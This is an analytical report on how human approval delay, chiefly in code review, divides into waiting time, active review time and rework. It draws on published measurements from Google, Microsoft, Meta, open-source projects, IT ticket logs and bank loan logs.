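# Waiting time and active review time in human approval

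## What is approval delay made of, and how is each part measured?

In many organisations, some work cannot take effect until someone other than its author approves it. For example, a manager signs a purchase order, an operations team clears a change to a live server, or a colleague reads new code before it is added to the product. AI agents, which are programs that use an AI model to carry out multi-step tasks, now face the same requirement at approval gates. An approval gate is a point where the agent cannot continue, or its work cannot take effect, until a person agrees. Approval latency is the elapsed time from the request for approval to the decision.

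Code review has probably left the fullest record of such delays, because the tools that host it timestamp almost every step. An author who wants to add code to a shared project submits a pull request, a proposed change that colleagues can read, comment on and accept. (Google calls it a change, Meta a diff, and the code-hosting platform GitLab a merge request.) A reviewer may accept it at once or ask for corrections, in which case the author edits the code and asks again. This can take several rounds. Once accepted, the code merges into the project.

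Approval latency has two main parts and usually a smaller one. Waiting time is the part in which the request is with a reviewer and nobody is examining it. Active review time is the time reviewers spend examining it. Rework time is the time the author spends changing the work between rounds of review. Cutting active review time means that people look less, or look faster, whereas cutting waiting time need not change how anyone looks at the work. So it helps to know the proportion between them, the active share:

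active share = active review time ÷ (waiting time + active review time)

Rework stays out of the formula because it would exist however promptly reviewers answered.

### One pull request on two clocks

Suppose an author opens a pull request at 10:00 on a Monday. The reviewer starts reviewing it at 15:00, reads for twenty minutes and asks for a correction. The author submits the correction by 16:00. The reviewer returns to it at 9:30 on Tuesday, reads for ten minutes and approves.

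| Interval | What happens | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 10:00–15:00 | The request waits | 5 h |
| Monday 15:00–15:20 | The reviewer reads and comments | 20 min |
| Monday 15:20–16:00 | The author fixes the code | 40 min |
| Monday 16:00–Tuesday 9:30 | The request waits | 17 h 30 min |
| Tuesday 9:30–9:40 | The reviewer reads and approves | 10 min |

Approval latency is 23 hours 40 minutes, made up of 22.5 hours of waiting, 30 minutes of review and 40 minutes of rework. The active share is review time divided by waiting plus review time, 0.5 ÷ 23, or about 2%.

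Most of that waiting was overnight. If only weekday hours from 9:00 to 17:00 count, the overnight wait shrinks from 17.5 hours to 1.5, total waiting falls to 6.5 hours, and the active share rises to 0.5 ÷ 7, about 7%. If the same work began on a Friday and the approval came the following Monday, waiting would be 70.5 calendar hours and the active share 0.7%, while the office-hours share would stay at 7%.

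Whether to measure delay in elapsed time or office hours depends on who bears it. A customer waiting for a fix loses the night and the weekend, and so does an agent that could have worked through both. A manager who wants to know whether reviewers respond promptly should count office hours. Written norms for reviewers are loose about which hours count, as shown by examples that Kudrjavets, Kumar and colleagues (2022) collected in *Mining Code Review Data to Understand Waiting Times Between Acceptance and Merging*. Chromium, the browser project, asks for a response within 24 hours, excluding weekends and holidays. Blender, which makes 3D graphics software, allows three working days. Google's published practice asks for feedback within "24 (working) hours", which could mean one day or three. Counting office hours also requires choosing whose hours to use, which is not obvious when the author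 is in London and the reviewer is in Seattle.

The example also assumes that the author started fixing the code immediately. If the author had first gone into a two-hour meeting, the request would have sat idle with its author, not a reviewer, so those two hours would be neither waiting time nor review time nor, strictly, rework. Timestamps cannot separate them from the forty minutes of fixing. Most measures attribute the whole interval to the author and leave it out.

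### Why the average delay describes almost nobody

Most approval delays are short, but a few are very long. If five requests wait 1, 2, 3, 4 and 90 hours, the mean is 20 hours, longer than four of the five waited. The median, or middle value, is 3 hours. Percentiles extend the same idea, so 90% of requests finish within the 90th percentile, or P90.

In the open-source reviews that Kudrjavets and colleagues studied, the mean time to a first response was much longer than the median. At FreeBSD, an operating-system project, the median was 4.4 hours and the mean was 101.8 hours. At Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, the median was 5.5 hours and the mean was 43.3 hours. Reporting only the median or only the mean would mislead readers.

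Slow requests make the mean overstate the typical delay, but the median hides them. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) reports times for vLLM and SGLang, two open-source projects for running large language models. In the latest vLLM figures, the median merged pull request took 1.04 days from start to finish, and the P90 was 16.8 days. For SGLang, the figures were 0.62 and 14.3 days. The study suggests that routine changes merge quickly while architecturally significant ones need long discussion. That may be right, but start-to-finish time combines waiting, reading and rework, so neglected requests would produce the same long tail.

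Authors also seem to mind the tail most. When Meta examined its data in early 2021, the median looked healthy but the 75th percentile did not. In a company-wide survey, engineers were less satisfied the longer the slowest quarter of their diffs took. Meta made the 75th percentile its target.

There is a trap here for anyone who wants to compute an active share from published statistics. Means add and subtract neatly; medians do not. Take three requests:

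- one waits 1 hour and gets 30 minutes of reading, a share of 33%;
- one waits 5 hours and gets 6 minutes, a share of 2.0%;
- one waits 30 hours and gets 15 minutes, a share of 0.8%.

The median share of approval delay spent reading is 2.0%. Dividing the median reading time by the sum of the median reading and waiting times gives 4.8%, and pooling all the hours gives 2.3%. Firms tend to publish separate medians for each part, so a share calculated from them is only a rough guide to the order of magnitude.

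### What event timestamps can and cannot separate

The easiest way to measure delay is to use the events that a review tool already stores (opened, commented, updated, approved, merged). He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) did this for 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software company in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*. They divide each pull request into a coding phase, a pickup phase and a review phase. Pickup time runs from opening to the first response by a human other than the author. Review lead runs from that response to merge or closure. Pickup time counts only human responses because automated accounts, which wrote about 38% of the review records, would otherwise have stopped the clock.

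Pickup time and review lead can each include both waiting and reviewing. For the Monday pull request, pickup time ends when the reviewer's comment appears at 15:20, so it includes twenty minutes of reading. Review lead runs from 15:20 on Monday to 9:40 on Tuesday, assuming that the merge follows at once, and nearly all of that is the overnight wait for another look. Treating review lead as review work would put reviewing at 77% of the delay, when it was actually 2%.

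| Measure | What it spans | In the example | What that contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pickup time | Opening to first human response | 5 h 20 min | 5 h waiting, 20 min reading |
| Review lead | First human response to merge or closure | 18 h 20 min | 17 h 30 min waiting, 40 min rework, 10 min reading |
| Time In Review | Every interval in which reviewers have the request | 23 h | 22 h 30 min waiting, 30 min reading |
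| Viewing time | Time the page is open in the review tool | 30 min | Reading only, if the reviewer closes the page |

A long review lead can therefore come from a thorough discussion, a slow author, or a corrected change that nobody went back to. Pickup time equals waiting time only when the first response is also the approval. In a decision tree that Kudrjavets and colleagues fitted to open-source reviews, changes that added fewer than 18 lines were more likely to be accepted immediately.

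Time In Review, Meta's main measure, accounts for multiple review rounds by adding up the time a diff spends awaiting reviewer action across all its review cycles, leaving out the time it spends with the author. *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation* (Rigby, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) defines the measure as the time when a diff is waiting for review or under active review. This is more exact than the company's own description, "waiting on review", which sounds like waiting time alone. Time In Review is therefore the denominator of the active share. It cannot give the numerator, because stored events record when a reviewer responded but not when the reviewer began to read.

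Two measures of elapsed time for the same work can give very different results. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026) compares diffs that went through RADAR, the company's automated reviewer for low-risk changes, with diffs that people reviewed. With RADAR, median "diff review wall time" was 35% lower and median "time to close" was "over 330%" lower. A duration can't fall by more than 100%, so the second figure presumably means that the median time to close was over 330% longer for human-reviewed diffs than for RADAR's. RADAR reviewed only changes that qualified as low-risk, so part of either difference may come from the kind of change rather than the kind of reviewer.

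### Timing the open page

A review tool can measure active review time directly by recording how long reviewers have a pull request open. Meta has called this viewing time Eyeball Time and, in later work, TimeSpent. Rigby and colleagues define it as the time reviewers spend examining each diff, counted as time on the diff's review page. They report that SmartBear's code-review tool has tracked it since 2006 to find reviewers who looked at a change too briefly for its size.

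Meta mostly uses viewing time as a guardrail, a metric that experimenters monitor to make sure it doesn't get worse. If a new feature shortens Time In Review and viewing time also drops, reviewers may be approving changes without really examining them. Viewing time also helps predict who will review a diff. In a model that Rigby and colleagues trained to suggest reviewers, the most important feature was the time a candidate had spent viewing the same author's diffs over the previous 90 days, which accounted for 34% of total feature importance.

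Viewing time can overstate or understate how long a reviewer spends examining a change. It can include time when the page is open but the reviewer is at lunch or thinking about something else. It leaves out time spent downloading and running the code, reading the surrounding files in an editor, or working out a problem away from the computer. Total viewing time can also exceed the author's wait, because two people who read the same diff during the same ten minutes add twenty minutes to the total.

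In a randomised experiment, these errors should affect both groups about equally, so a real fall in viewing time will still show. An absolute claim, such as that reviewing takes 2% of the delay, needs more caution because there is no comparison group to cancel the error. Still, when the measured share is that small, the page would have to miss a lot of review time for the true share to be large. If the reviewer in the Monday example had spent another hour thinking away from the screen, the active share would have been 1.5 ÷ 23, or under 7% on the calendar clock.

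### Rebuilding the work from many tools

*Enabling the Study of Software Development Behavior with Cross-Tool Logs*, by Jaspan, Jorde and colleagues, describes InSession, a Google system that collects logs from more than 100 tools, including the code-review tool, code search, editors, bug trackers, email and calendars. It keeps the events that a developer actively starts, such as a click, and groups them into sessions. Two events belong to the same session if they occur on the same day, are within ten minutes of each other, and concern the same task (or have no task label). InSession then joins neighbouring sessions, so that an unlabelled search in the middle of a review counts towards the review.

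The sessions are used to measure reviewers' and authors' time separately. Reviewing time is the total length of a developer's sessions that contain review-tool events for an unmerged change they are assigned to review. Shepherding time is the total length of an author's sessions that contain review-tool events for their own change, after review has begun and before the code is final. It approximates rework time without the author's idle hours, which timestamps alone could not separate out.

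The ten-minute rule can undercount review time. Suppose the Monday reviewer opens the change at 15:00, clicks on a file at 15:03, then reads without touching anything and posts a comment at 15:20. The seventeen-minute gap ends the session, so a system that logs only clicks counts three minutes of review instead of twenty. When Jaspan and colleagues added records of the review window gaining and losing focus, measurable review activity rose by about two hours per engineer per week, which suggests that older figures based only on click logs were too low.

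Jaspan and colleagues also checked the system against diaries that 25 Google engineers kept for one working day. They scored agreement between the diaries and the logs on a scale from −1 (perfect disagreement) to 1 (perfect agreement). Reviewing time scored 0.81, close to email at 0.84 and above meetings at 0.74, while general development time scored only 0.45. The records differed because some tools had no logs, some meetings were missing from the calendar, and people did two things at once or forgot to write things down. The researchers treat neither record as the truth. The sample is small, and a score of this type probably counts the many hours when both records show no reviewing as agreement, which raises the score for any activity that fills a small part of the day. Even so, the study includes a validation, which published measures of review time rarely do.

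Measuring reviewers' and authors' active time separately shows how a change affects each group. Google certifies engineers in good style for a programming language and calls the certificate "readability". Jaspan and colleagues looked at about 200,000 code reviews for authors who went through the process. Once certified, C++ authors needed 4.5% less reviewing time from their colleagues and 10.5% less shepherding time of their own. For Java, shepherding time dropped 10.0%, and the drop in reviewing time was not statistically significant. Elapsed time would have combined reviewing and shepherding with the wait.

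InSession cannot record review that happens outside the tools. If the author explains the change to the reviewer in person, the log shows an approval and almost no reviewing time.

### Open-source reviews: an unexplained wait and a forgotten one

Outside the large firms, researchers usually have only timestamps. Kudrjavets and colleagues show how much can be learned from them. They gathered 569,914 reviews from open-source projects on two review tools, Gerrit and Phabricator, and kept the 350,043 that somebody other than the author had accepted and that eventually merged. This filter excludes requests that nobody ever answered, so the medians make an author's prospects at the time of the request look better than they are.

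| Median hours from opening to… | Gerrit | Phabricator |
|---|---|---|
| first human response | 4 | 5 |
| acceptance | 42 | 16 |
| merge | 49 | 52 |

To find out why first responses were late, the researchers sampled 100 reviews from each tool in which the response had taken longer than an eight-hour working day and read their histories. Reviewers gave a reason in only 2% of cases, usually that something else had come up. For the rest, the researchers concluded that the reason cannot be determined because "such data is not tracked anywhere". They add that the reading itself may have been quick once it began. Viewing times or session logs like those Meta and Google keep would show when the reading began, but not why it had not begun sooner.

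Reviews can also be delayed after the decision. On Phabricator, somebody has to start the merge by hand, and the wait between acceptance and merging took up a median of 29% (Blender) to 63% (FreeBSD) of a review's total time. On Gerrit, which by default merges a change automatically once it meets the conditions, the median was 1% or less. Kudrjavets and colleagues infer that automatic merging could speed up Phabricator reviews by 29–63%.

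That looks like an upper limit. In their data, 42% to 59% of accepted Phabricator reviews, depending on the project, had no human activity between acceptance and merge, and in those the interval does look like idle time. In the rest, people were still commenting or the author was still updating the code. Authors updated the code after acceptance in 16% to 46% of reviews. The paper notes that the interval gives people a "safety buffer" in which to reconsider, though somebody asked for changes after acceptance in only 1% to 4% of reviews.

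Approval latency ends at the decision, so a figure that runs to the merge includes a delay that reviewers could not have shortened. If the Monday author got approval at 9:40 on Tuesday and merged at 16:00, review lead would grow by more than six hours even though no one's reviewing had changed.

### Elapsed time as a stand-in for effort

Managers and researchers often use the duration of a review as a proxy for the work involved. In *Toward the Optimization of Peer Review Effort in DevOps*, a doctoral thesis that draws on merge requests from two companies and several open-source projects, Kansab (2026) argues that duration is a poor proxy. It depends on whether reviewers are available, how urgent the change is and what people settle in conversation outside the tool. A deadline can shorten a review and a busy week can lengthen it, even when the amount of work is the same.

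*An Empirical Study on the Amount of Changes Required for Merge Request Acceptance* (Kansab, Sayagh and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper that became part of the thesis, found that the number of lines authors changed after submission did not correlate with how long the review took, across more than 23,600 merge requests in four GitLab projects. As extreme examples, it mentions a merge request that changed two lines and took more than three months to merge, and another that changed 4,370 lines and merged in four hours.

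Kansab proposes those post-submission changes as a measure of effort that does not depend on time. Between 66% and 73% of merge requests in the four projects needed at least some changes. The measure is a useful complement to time, as Kansab presents it, and Kansab does not claim that it captures effort in full. It counts only what review caused the author to change, so a reviewer who studies a change for an hour and finds nothing wrong scores zero, while one who asks for a new naming scheme can score hundreds of lines in a minute. It also cannot show how approval delay divides into waiting and reviewing, because it measures neither.

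The thesis also points out that many merge requests are not ordinary requests for review, which is a problem for every timestamp study. Kansab, Bordeleau and Tizghadam (2025), in *On The Impact of Merge Request Deviations on Code Review Practices*, examined 26,700 merge requests from four teams at a networking-software company and defined seven kinds of deviation from the usual sequence of submitting, reviewing, revising and approving. These include drafts that the author did not yet want reviewed, routine updates to library version numbers, removal of dead code, and reversals of earlier changes. Deviations made up as much as 37% of a project's merge requests, and library updates accounted for more than a third of the deviations in several projects.

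Deviations such as drafts and version bumps can bias a delay figure in either direction. A draft that an author opens on Monday and finishes on Friday appears to have waited four days for review, although no review was due. A version bump that goes through in a minute lowers the median and makes reviewers look faster than they are on work that needs reading. When Kansab and colleagues removed the deviations from the data behind models that predict review time, the models' performance improved significantly in 53% of cases, and the ranking of factors by importance changed strongly in 47%.

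Cleaning the data by rule, such as by dropping every merge request with no visible review activity, does not quite work either. Kansab and colleagues report that some of these requests were ordinary changes that a colleague had reviewed in person at the office.

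## How much of code-review delay is waiting at Google, Microsoft and Meta?

Waiting probably made up the large majority of code-review time at Google, Microsoft and Meta. All three companies log how long a review lasts and how long people are active in the review tool, but none of the studies below gives the active share itself. Researchers at the companies have published one figure or the other, mostly for different years and different sets of changes. Estimates pieced together from these figures put the active share between about 2% and a little under 20%. Nearly all the figures date from 2010 to 2021, before AI agents wrote much of the code at these firms, and the one recent update comes from Meta.

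### How long reviews lasted

In *Modern Code Review*, Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues (2018) analysed logs of about 9 million changes that Google's developers made between January 2014 and July 2016. The median wait for first feedback was under an hour for small changes and about five hours for very large ones. Across changes of all sizes, the median for the whole review process was under four hours. During the working week, developers committed 70% of changes to the codebase within 24 hours of sending them out for review.

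Most of these reviews were light. The median change altered 24 lines, more than three quarters of changes had a single reviewer, and over 80% needed at most one round of the author resolving comments. The sample excludes unreviewed changes and changes not yet merged into the codebase.

Reviews took longer at Microsoft. Sadowski and colleagues cite median times to approval that Rigby and Bird published in 2013: 14.7 hours for the Bing search engine, 19.8 for the SQL Server database and 18.9 for Office. The medians were similar at the chip maker AMD (17.5 hours) and in Chrome OS, an open-source project that Google leads (15.7 hours). The Microsoft reviews date from 2010 to 2013. CodeFlow, the company's review tool, did not reliably record when a review ended, so Rigby and Bird used the last comment or sign-off, which can come some time after the approval that mattered.

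Most of the Microsoft reviews got a first response within a few hours, but the median review lasted 15 to 20 hours. Most of the typical delay therefore came after the first response, while the change was back with its author or waiting for another look. Two people typically took part in a review, compared with one at Google, so the author also had to wait for a second person.

*Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs* (Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford, 2015) gives a higher median for Microsoft, about 24 hours from the request to the last necessary sign-off, and adds that many reviews last days or weeks. Sadowski and colleagues cite the 24-hour median as a separate finding, but Czerwonka and colleagues credit it to Rigby and Bird, whose three Microsoft medians are all under 20 hours. The 24-hour figure looks like a rounded version of the same data, so it adds no independent evidence.

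Meta's figures are vaguer. In early 2021, Meta found that its median Time In Review was "only a few hours", and that at the 75th percentile review time increased "by as much as a day". It is unclear whether the slowest quarter of diffs took at least about a day or at least a day plus a few hours. Time In Review excludes rework, but Google's four-hour figure includes it, so similar numbers would mean a somewhat longer wait at Meta.

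| Firm and period | What the figure spans | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Google, 2014–2016 | Request to first feedback | Median under 1 h (small changes) to about 5 h (very large) |
| Google, 2014–2016 | Whole review process | Median under 4 h |
| Microsoft, 2010–2013 | Request to last comment or sign-off | Medians of 14.7, 18.9 and 19.8 h in three products |
| Meta, early 2021 | Time In Review | Median a few hours, and up to about a day longer at the 75th percentile |

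The firms' medians don't show which firm's reviewers work most promptly, because Google's changes were smaller than Microsoft's and usually needed one approval. Meta also needs only one reviewer to accept a diff, according to Rigby and colleagues.

### How long reviewers worked

Google has published two measures of active review time, and they appear to disagree. For the first, a weekly total, Sadowski and colleagues added up each developer's logged sessions on other people's uncommitted changes over five weeks from October 2016, with the same ten-minute cut-off as InSession. Developers spent a mean of 3.2 hours a week reviewing (median 2.6). The median developer reviewed four changes a week, and 80% of reviewers handled fewer than ten.

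The second measure is active time per change. Egelman, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2020) calculated it in *Predicting Developers’ Negative Feelings about Code Review*, a study of pushback, their term for unnecessary interpersonal conflict while a reviewer is blocking a change. They wanted thresholds for identifying unusually laborious reviews. Reviewers’ active time is the total time all reviewers spent viewing, commenting on or working on the change, including time looking things up in documentation.

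| Per change at Google | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers' active time | 14 seconds | 4 minutes | 48 minutes |
| Author's active time, from request to merge | 2 seconds | 13 minutes | 112 minutes |
| Batches of comments sent by either side | 2 | 3 | 9 |

The study's thresholds are 90th percentiles, which represent long reviews. The median review took four minutes of reviewers' time. Authors spent more time than reviewers, but the two medians add up to only 17 minutes.

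Jacek Czerwonka, who led the team that studied Microsoft's review tools, told the computing magazine Communications of the ACM that some 40,000 people spent an average of about 20 minutes a day each actively working in CodeFlow, one of those tools. He distinguished this from the time the tool was open, because people often keep several reviews open and do a little of each when they have a free moment. He did not say what period this covered. The figure probably includes authors answering comments as well as reviewers, since both use the tool.

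Twenty minutes a day is about 1.7 hours over a working week. Czerwonka and colleagues had earlier written that developers spend an average of six hours a week reviewing other people's changes, but they took that figure from an outside survey by Bosu and Carver. Sadowski and colleagues cite the same survey as 6.4 hours a week. Open-source contributors reported the time themselves, so the figure shouldn't be used in an estimate for Microsoft.

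Meta's data on viewing time would be better evidence than any of this, but its 2021 account gives no figure for viewing time, so Meta's publications provide only the total delay.

### Estimating the active share

The obvious way to estimate active review time per change at Google is to divide the median weekly review time, 2.6 hours, by the median number of changes reviewed per week, four. The result, 39 minutes, is 16% of a four-hour review process, or slightly more because the median process took less than four hours.

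This estimate is rough because the developer with the median number of hours may not be the one with the median number of reviews, and the hours and counts come from different periods. Sadowski and colleagues also counted someone as a reviewer only if they approved the change, while the hours include any time spent on a colleague's uncommitted change. Time spent on changes that a person read but did not approve makes the figure per approved change too high.

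The biggest problem is that 39 minutes is close to an average, whereas four hours is a median. The per-change data show how much this matters. If the typical change got four minutes of reviewing and took four hours, reviewing took up about 2% of that time.

Skew explains most of the gap between 4 minutes and 39. If review times are lognormal, a standard distribution for durations with a long upper tail, then a median of 4 minutes and a 90th percentile of 48 give a spread parameter of σ = ln(48 ÷ 4) ÷ 1.28 ≈ 1.94. The mean is then 4 × e^(σ²/2), or about 26 minutes. Actual review times may not follow this distribution, but the calculation shows that a four-minute median is compatible with a mean of around half an hour. It also suggests that a minority of long reviews took up most of Google's reviewing hours.

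A fairer calculation compares averages with averages. Sadowski and colleagues describe more than 25,000 developers making more than 20,000 changes each workday. At an average of 3.2 hours a week each, 25,000 developers would spend 80,000 hours reviewing 100,000 changes, or 48 minutes a change.

Google has not published a mean latency to go with this, but the published figures give a lower limit for it. If 30% of changes took at least 24 hours to commit, the mean was at least 7.2 hours, even if every other change was committed instantly. So reviewing took at most 11% of the total time between request and commit. The true share should be lower, since the other 70% also took time and some of the slow 30% must have taken much longer than a day.

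Two corrections would raise the active share. First, the time to commit includes rework and any delay after approval, neither of which belongs in the denominator. Second, the 2016 logs probably missed some reading. Jaspan and colleagues recorded two more hours per engineer per week by logging window focus. If all of that was reviewing and the 2016 logs missed the same amount, the average would be 5.2 hours a week, or 78 minutes a change, and the limit would rise from 11% to 18%.

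Estimating the time spent on each review at Microsoft also requires knowing how many reviews each person does. *Appendix to Code Reviewing in the Trenches* (Greiler, Bird and colleagues, 2016) reports a March 2015 survey of Microsoft developers that got 911 answers from 4,300 invitations. In the week before the survey, 39% had reviewed at least once a day, 36% a couple of times, 12% once and 13% not at all. Two to five reviews a week is therefore a reasonable range for the middle of the group. Dividing 100 minutes a week by that range gives 20 to 50 minutes per review. One reviewer's time would be 2% to 6% of the medians of 14.7 to 19.8 hours, and a second reviewer who worked as long would roughly double that share.

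| Estimate | Active review time | Elapsed time | Active share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, weekly hours ÷ weekly reviews | 39 min | Median under 4 h | About 16% |
| Google, typical change | 4 min | Median under 4 h | About 2% |
| Google, all changes pooled | 48 min (78 with the logging correction) | Mean of at least 7.2 h | At most 11% (18%) |
| Microsoft, one reviewer | 20–50 min | Medians of 14.7–19.8 h | 2–6% |

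The 2% is the more useful figure for the author of a change who wants to know what the delay on an ordinary change consists of. A firm asking how much of its total review delay would remain if every reviewer started immediately would need the pooled figure, because long reviews count for more in the total.

### Could reviewing be the larger part?

Active review would have to take more than two hours to make up over half of a four-hour review. At Google, it took 48 minutes or less in nine reviews out of ten.

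The published percentiles also support a stronger argument, which holds however reviewing time and delay are related. About 30% of Google's changes took a day or more to commit, and about 10% got more than 48 minutes of reviewing. Even if every change in that 10% was also slow, at least about 20% of all changes took a day or more and got 48 minutes of reviewing or less. For those changes, reviewing was at most about 3% of the elapsed time. This assumes that the distribution in the 2020 study also holds for the changes of 2014 to 2016.

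The other 97% includes rework and time when the change sat idle with its author, so reviewers weren't responsible for all of it. Meta's Time In Review excludes both, which is one reason a published viewing-time figure from Meta would be useful.

Very large changes are the most likely exception because they take longest to read, but they also took longest to get first feedback, at about five hours. If a reviewer spent 48 minutes of that time reading, reading would account for 16% of it. The reviewer would need to read for two and a half hours to reach half.

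For some small changes, active review is probably a large share of the delay. Half of Google's small changes got feedback within an hour, and some presumably got it within minutes. If a reviewer opens a change after six minutes and spends four minutes on it, active review is 40% of the delay. But these quick reviews leave little delay to remove and add almost nothing to total waiting time.

A more serious objection is that some review happens outside the tools. Greiler and colleagues sat with four Microsoft teams for about a week each and saw review work that no log would have recorded. Once, a reviewer and an author spent more than 90 minutes together on a complicated problem. One team lead described a change so large that it took at least an hour just to look over. Even so, a 90-minute session would be only 8% of an 18.9-hour review, the median for Office. Unlogged work would have to be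 both long and common to overturn the estimates, which is unlikely at Google, where the median change is 24 lines.

In the Microsoft survey, developers ranked getting timely feedback as the top challenge in code review, with a weighted score of 1,944. The size of reviews came second at 1,406, and understanding the code's purpose was fourth at 1,243. One interviewee described usually sending out the code, reminding the reviewers about a day later, and knocking on their office doors half a day after that. These rankings don't measure how the time is divided, but they are what one would expect if waiting is the larger part of the delay.

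### What a 24-hour norm allows

Written expectations allow much more time than a typical review takes at Google or Meta. Kudrjavets and Rastogi (2023), in *Does Code Review Speed Matter for Practitioners?*, compared company guidance, published research and their own experience, and concluded that 24 hours is the de facto expected response time in industry. Google's norm, for example, is 24 working hours, and researchers at Meta found that reviews start to feel slow after about 24 hours. In the *Communications of the ACM* interview, Christian Bird of Microsoft said that some teams there wanted every review completed within 24 hours. Open-source projects allow more time. Mozilla's reviewers aim to respond within a couple of days, or at least within a week, and according to the Linux kernel's guidance, a response may take more than a week in busy periods.

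Google's guidance is explicitly about how fast a reviewer responds, and less about how long a change takes to get through the whole process. The Microsoft teams' target covers the entire review. A reviewer who answers each of three rounds just inside a day meets Google's norm but misses the Microsoft teams' target by almost two days, because the author has waited nearly three. Developers seem to care more about the total time. When Kudrjavets and Rastogi surveyed 75 engineers, about half from industry and half from open source, the respondents ranked time to merge as the most useful measure, followed by time to acceptance and then time to first response.

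A reviewer who waits the full 24 hours to start on a change that takes four minutes to read still meets the norm, with an active share of 0.3%. So for most changes, the 24 hours allows time for the reviewer's other work.

### Meta since 2025

*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, from May 2026, reports that diffs per developer per month rose 51% in a year, and attributes more than 80% of the increase to AI agents. Over the same period, significant lines per diff landed by a person rose 105.9%. The proportion of diffs reviewed within 24 hours fell, and some large groups had thousands of diffs awaiting review. The paper's explanation is that code creation has sped up while review is still limited by "human attention and calendar time".

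It does not give the new proportion, a current median or a viewing time, so readers cannot calculate how much longer the wait has become since 2021. Active review time may well have risen too, because larger diffs should take longer to read.

Still, slower reading can explain only a little of the missed 24-hour marks. If Meta's reviewers had been spending about four minutes on a typical diff, as Google's did, and reading time had doubled along with diff length, a typical review would have taken about four minutes longer. Even a 48-minute review would have taken only 48 minutes longer, which could push a diff past 24 hours only if it was already close to the limit. The more likely cause is that more diffs were waiting for the same reviewers, in which case the active share at Meta has probably fallen since 2021.

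## Do tickets and other approval queues show the same pattern?

Loan applications and factory orders also spend most of their elapsed time waiting, and IT tickets probably do too. These records are weaker evidence about approval than the code-review logs because they mostly cover other work, such as repairing a fault or completing a customer's paperwork. Some of the waiting is also for the customer rather than a reviewer.

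### What a ticket's status shows

A ticket system, such as an IT help desk's, records the status of every request and the time of each status change. Suppose a ticket enters the queue at 9:00, a team accepts it at 9:30, and an engineer sets it to In Progress at 11:00 and to Resolved at 15:00. Subtracting the timestamps gives two hours of waiting and four hours of work. But the engineer may have gone to lunch during those four hours, or fixed the fault in twenty minutes and not remembered to update the ticket until 15:00.

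One of the few public ticket records comes from the Business Process Intelligence Challenge, a competition in which academics publish an organisation's event log and invite others to analyse it. The 2013 log covers 7,554 incidents at Volvo's IT arm in Belgium. In *Process Mining in Information Technology Incident Management*, Bautista, Akbar and colleagues (2013) counted time in the In Progress status as productive, and time in Queued and Assigned as unproductive. They put the various Wait statuses under "other" because the data did not show whether an outside organisation was helping during those hours.

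Bautista and colleagues do not give an overall active share. Their nearest figure concerns incidents that a support team passed on and later had to work on again. Across 952 such incidents, they estimate 38,366 extra hours In Progress, or about 40 per incident, and 93,201 extra hours of waiting for the customer. In Progress was therefore 29% of the extra time, or 41% if the waiting total includes the In Progress hours. Both shares probably overstate the time spent working. They treat the 40 hours as labour, which would mean an extra working week of effort on each incident. It seems more likely that the status often stayed at In Progress overnight or while the engineer did something else.

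Staff can also reduce the official turnaround time by changing a ticket's status. Volvo's system has a status called Wait-User for tickets that need something from the customer, and time in that status does not count towards the official turnaround. The company suspected some staff of using it to improve their figures. Incidents that used Wait-User lasted seven times as long as the rest, and the status itself accounted for 17% to 20% of the difference. It isn't possible to tell from the log which uses were legitimate. In any approval system with a "returned for information" status, an approver can likewise shorten the reported delay without the requester getting an answer sooner.

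The shortest and longest incidents in the Volvo data are also hard to interpret. Help-desk staff closed 1,882 incidents, a quarter of the total, while the customer was still on the phone. Another 255 lasted more than 50 days, mostly in the queue, and Bautista and colleagues suspect that somebody had solved some of these without recording it.

### Logs that show when a step began

Some systems record when each step starts and finishes, which separates waiting time from processing time more cleanly. *Why am I Waiting?* (Lashkevich, Milani and colleagues, 2022) measures waiting time from when a step is enabled, meaning it could first begin, to when someone starts it. Processing time runs from then until they finish.

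Systems often don't record the enabled time, so analysts have to estimate it from the step before. This takes some care when steps can run in parallel. For example, once a clerk registers an invoice, one colleague can notify the supplier while another posts the invoice to the accounts. The posting step has been waiting since registration, even if the log lists the notification in between.

The 2012 Challenge log has start and completion times for the manual steps in 13,087 applications for loans and overdrafts at a Dutch bank. In *Process Mining-Driven Optimization of a Consumer Loan Approvals Process*, Bautista, Wangikar and Akbar (2012) used these times to calculate how long staff worked on each application. They left out 3,429 applications that the bank declined instantly and divided the rest into tenths by the amount requested. Staff spent an average of 24 minutes on each application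 in the tenth requesting the least and 16 minutes in the next. Approvals began around day 7, and by about day 23 the bank had closed more than 80% of the applications it eventually approved.

Twenty-four minutes is 0.2% of a week. The share for approved loans must be higher, because the bank approved only 5% of the applications in the smallest tenth, and applications that drop out early need less work. But even four hours of work would be only 2.4% of a week, and most approvals took longer than a week.

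The other 97% includes time that applicants spent deciding whether to accept an offer, so loan officers didn't necessarily leave applications idle for all of it. The bank sent an offer to 5,015 applicants, and 3,254 sent it back. The time an applicant takes to decide is neither waiting time nor active review time in the sense used for code review. The Challenge's 2017 log came from the same bank, and van Dongen (2017), in *BPI Challenge 2017*, describes it as covering online applications filed in 2016. *Insights into the Consumer Loan Application process of a Dutch bank* (2017), an analysis of that log, found that most of the elapsed time fell in three parts of the process, the first of which was sending offers and getting documents from the customer.

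One step in the 2012 log does resemble approval. After an offer comes back, a member of staff assesses the application. The bank approved 2,246 of the 3,254 applications that reached this step and declined 754. Anyone with the log could measure how long each returned offer waited for assessment and how long the assessment took, which would come much closer to an active share for approval than the figures for the whole process. The 2017 log would be better still, because it also records when staff suspended and resumed manual steps, as Wangikar, Chandra and colleagues (2017) note, so overnight breaks would not count as active time.

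### How the waiting divides by cause

Lashkevich and colleagues also tried to explain the waiting. Their method belongs to process mining, a set of techniques for reconstructing how work was done from event logs. It assigns every hour of waiting between two steps to one of five causes:

- batching, when an item waits for others to arrive so that someone can process them together;
- contention, when the person who will do the work is busy with items that arrived earlier;
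- prioritisation, when that person is busy with items that arrived later;
- unavailability, when the person is off duty;
- outside causes, which cover everything else, including work on another process.

Suppose three invoices become ready to pay at 10:00, 10:20 and 11:00, and a clerk pays them together at 13:00. The first invoice waited an hour because of batching, until the last one was ready at 11:00. The method then assigns the two hours from 11:00 to 13:00 to one or more of the other causes, based on what the clerk was doing during that time.

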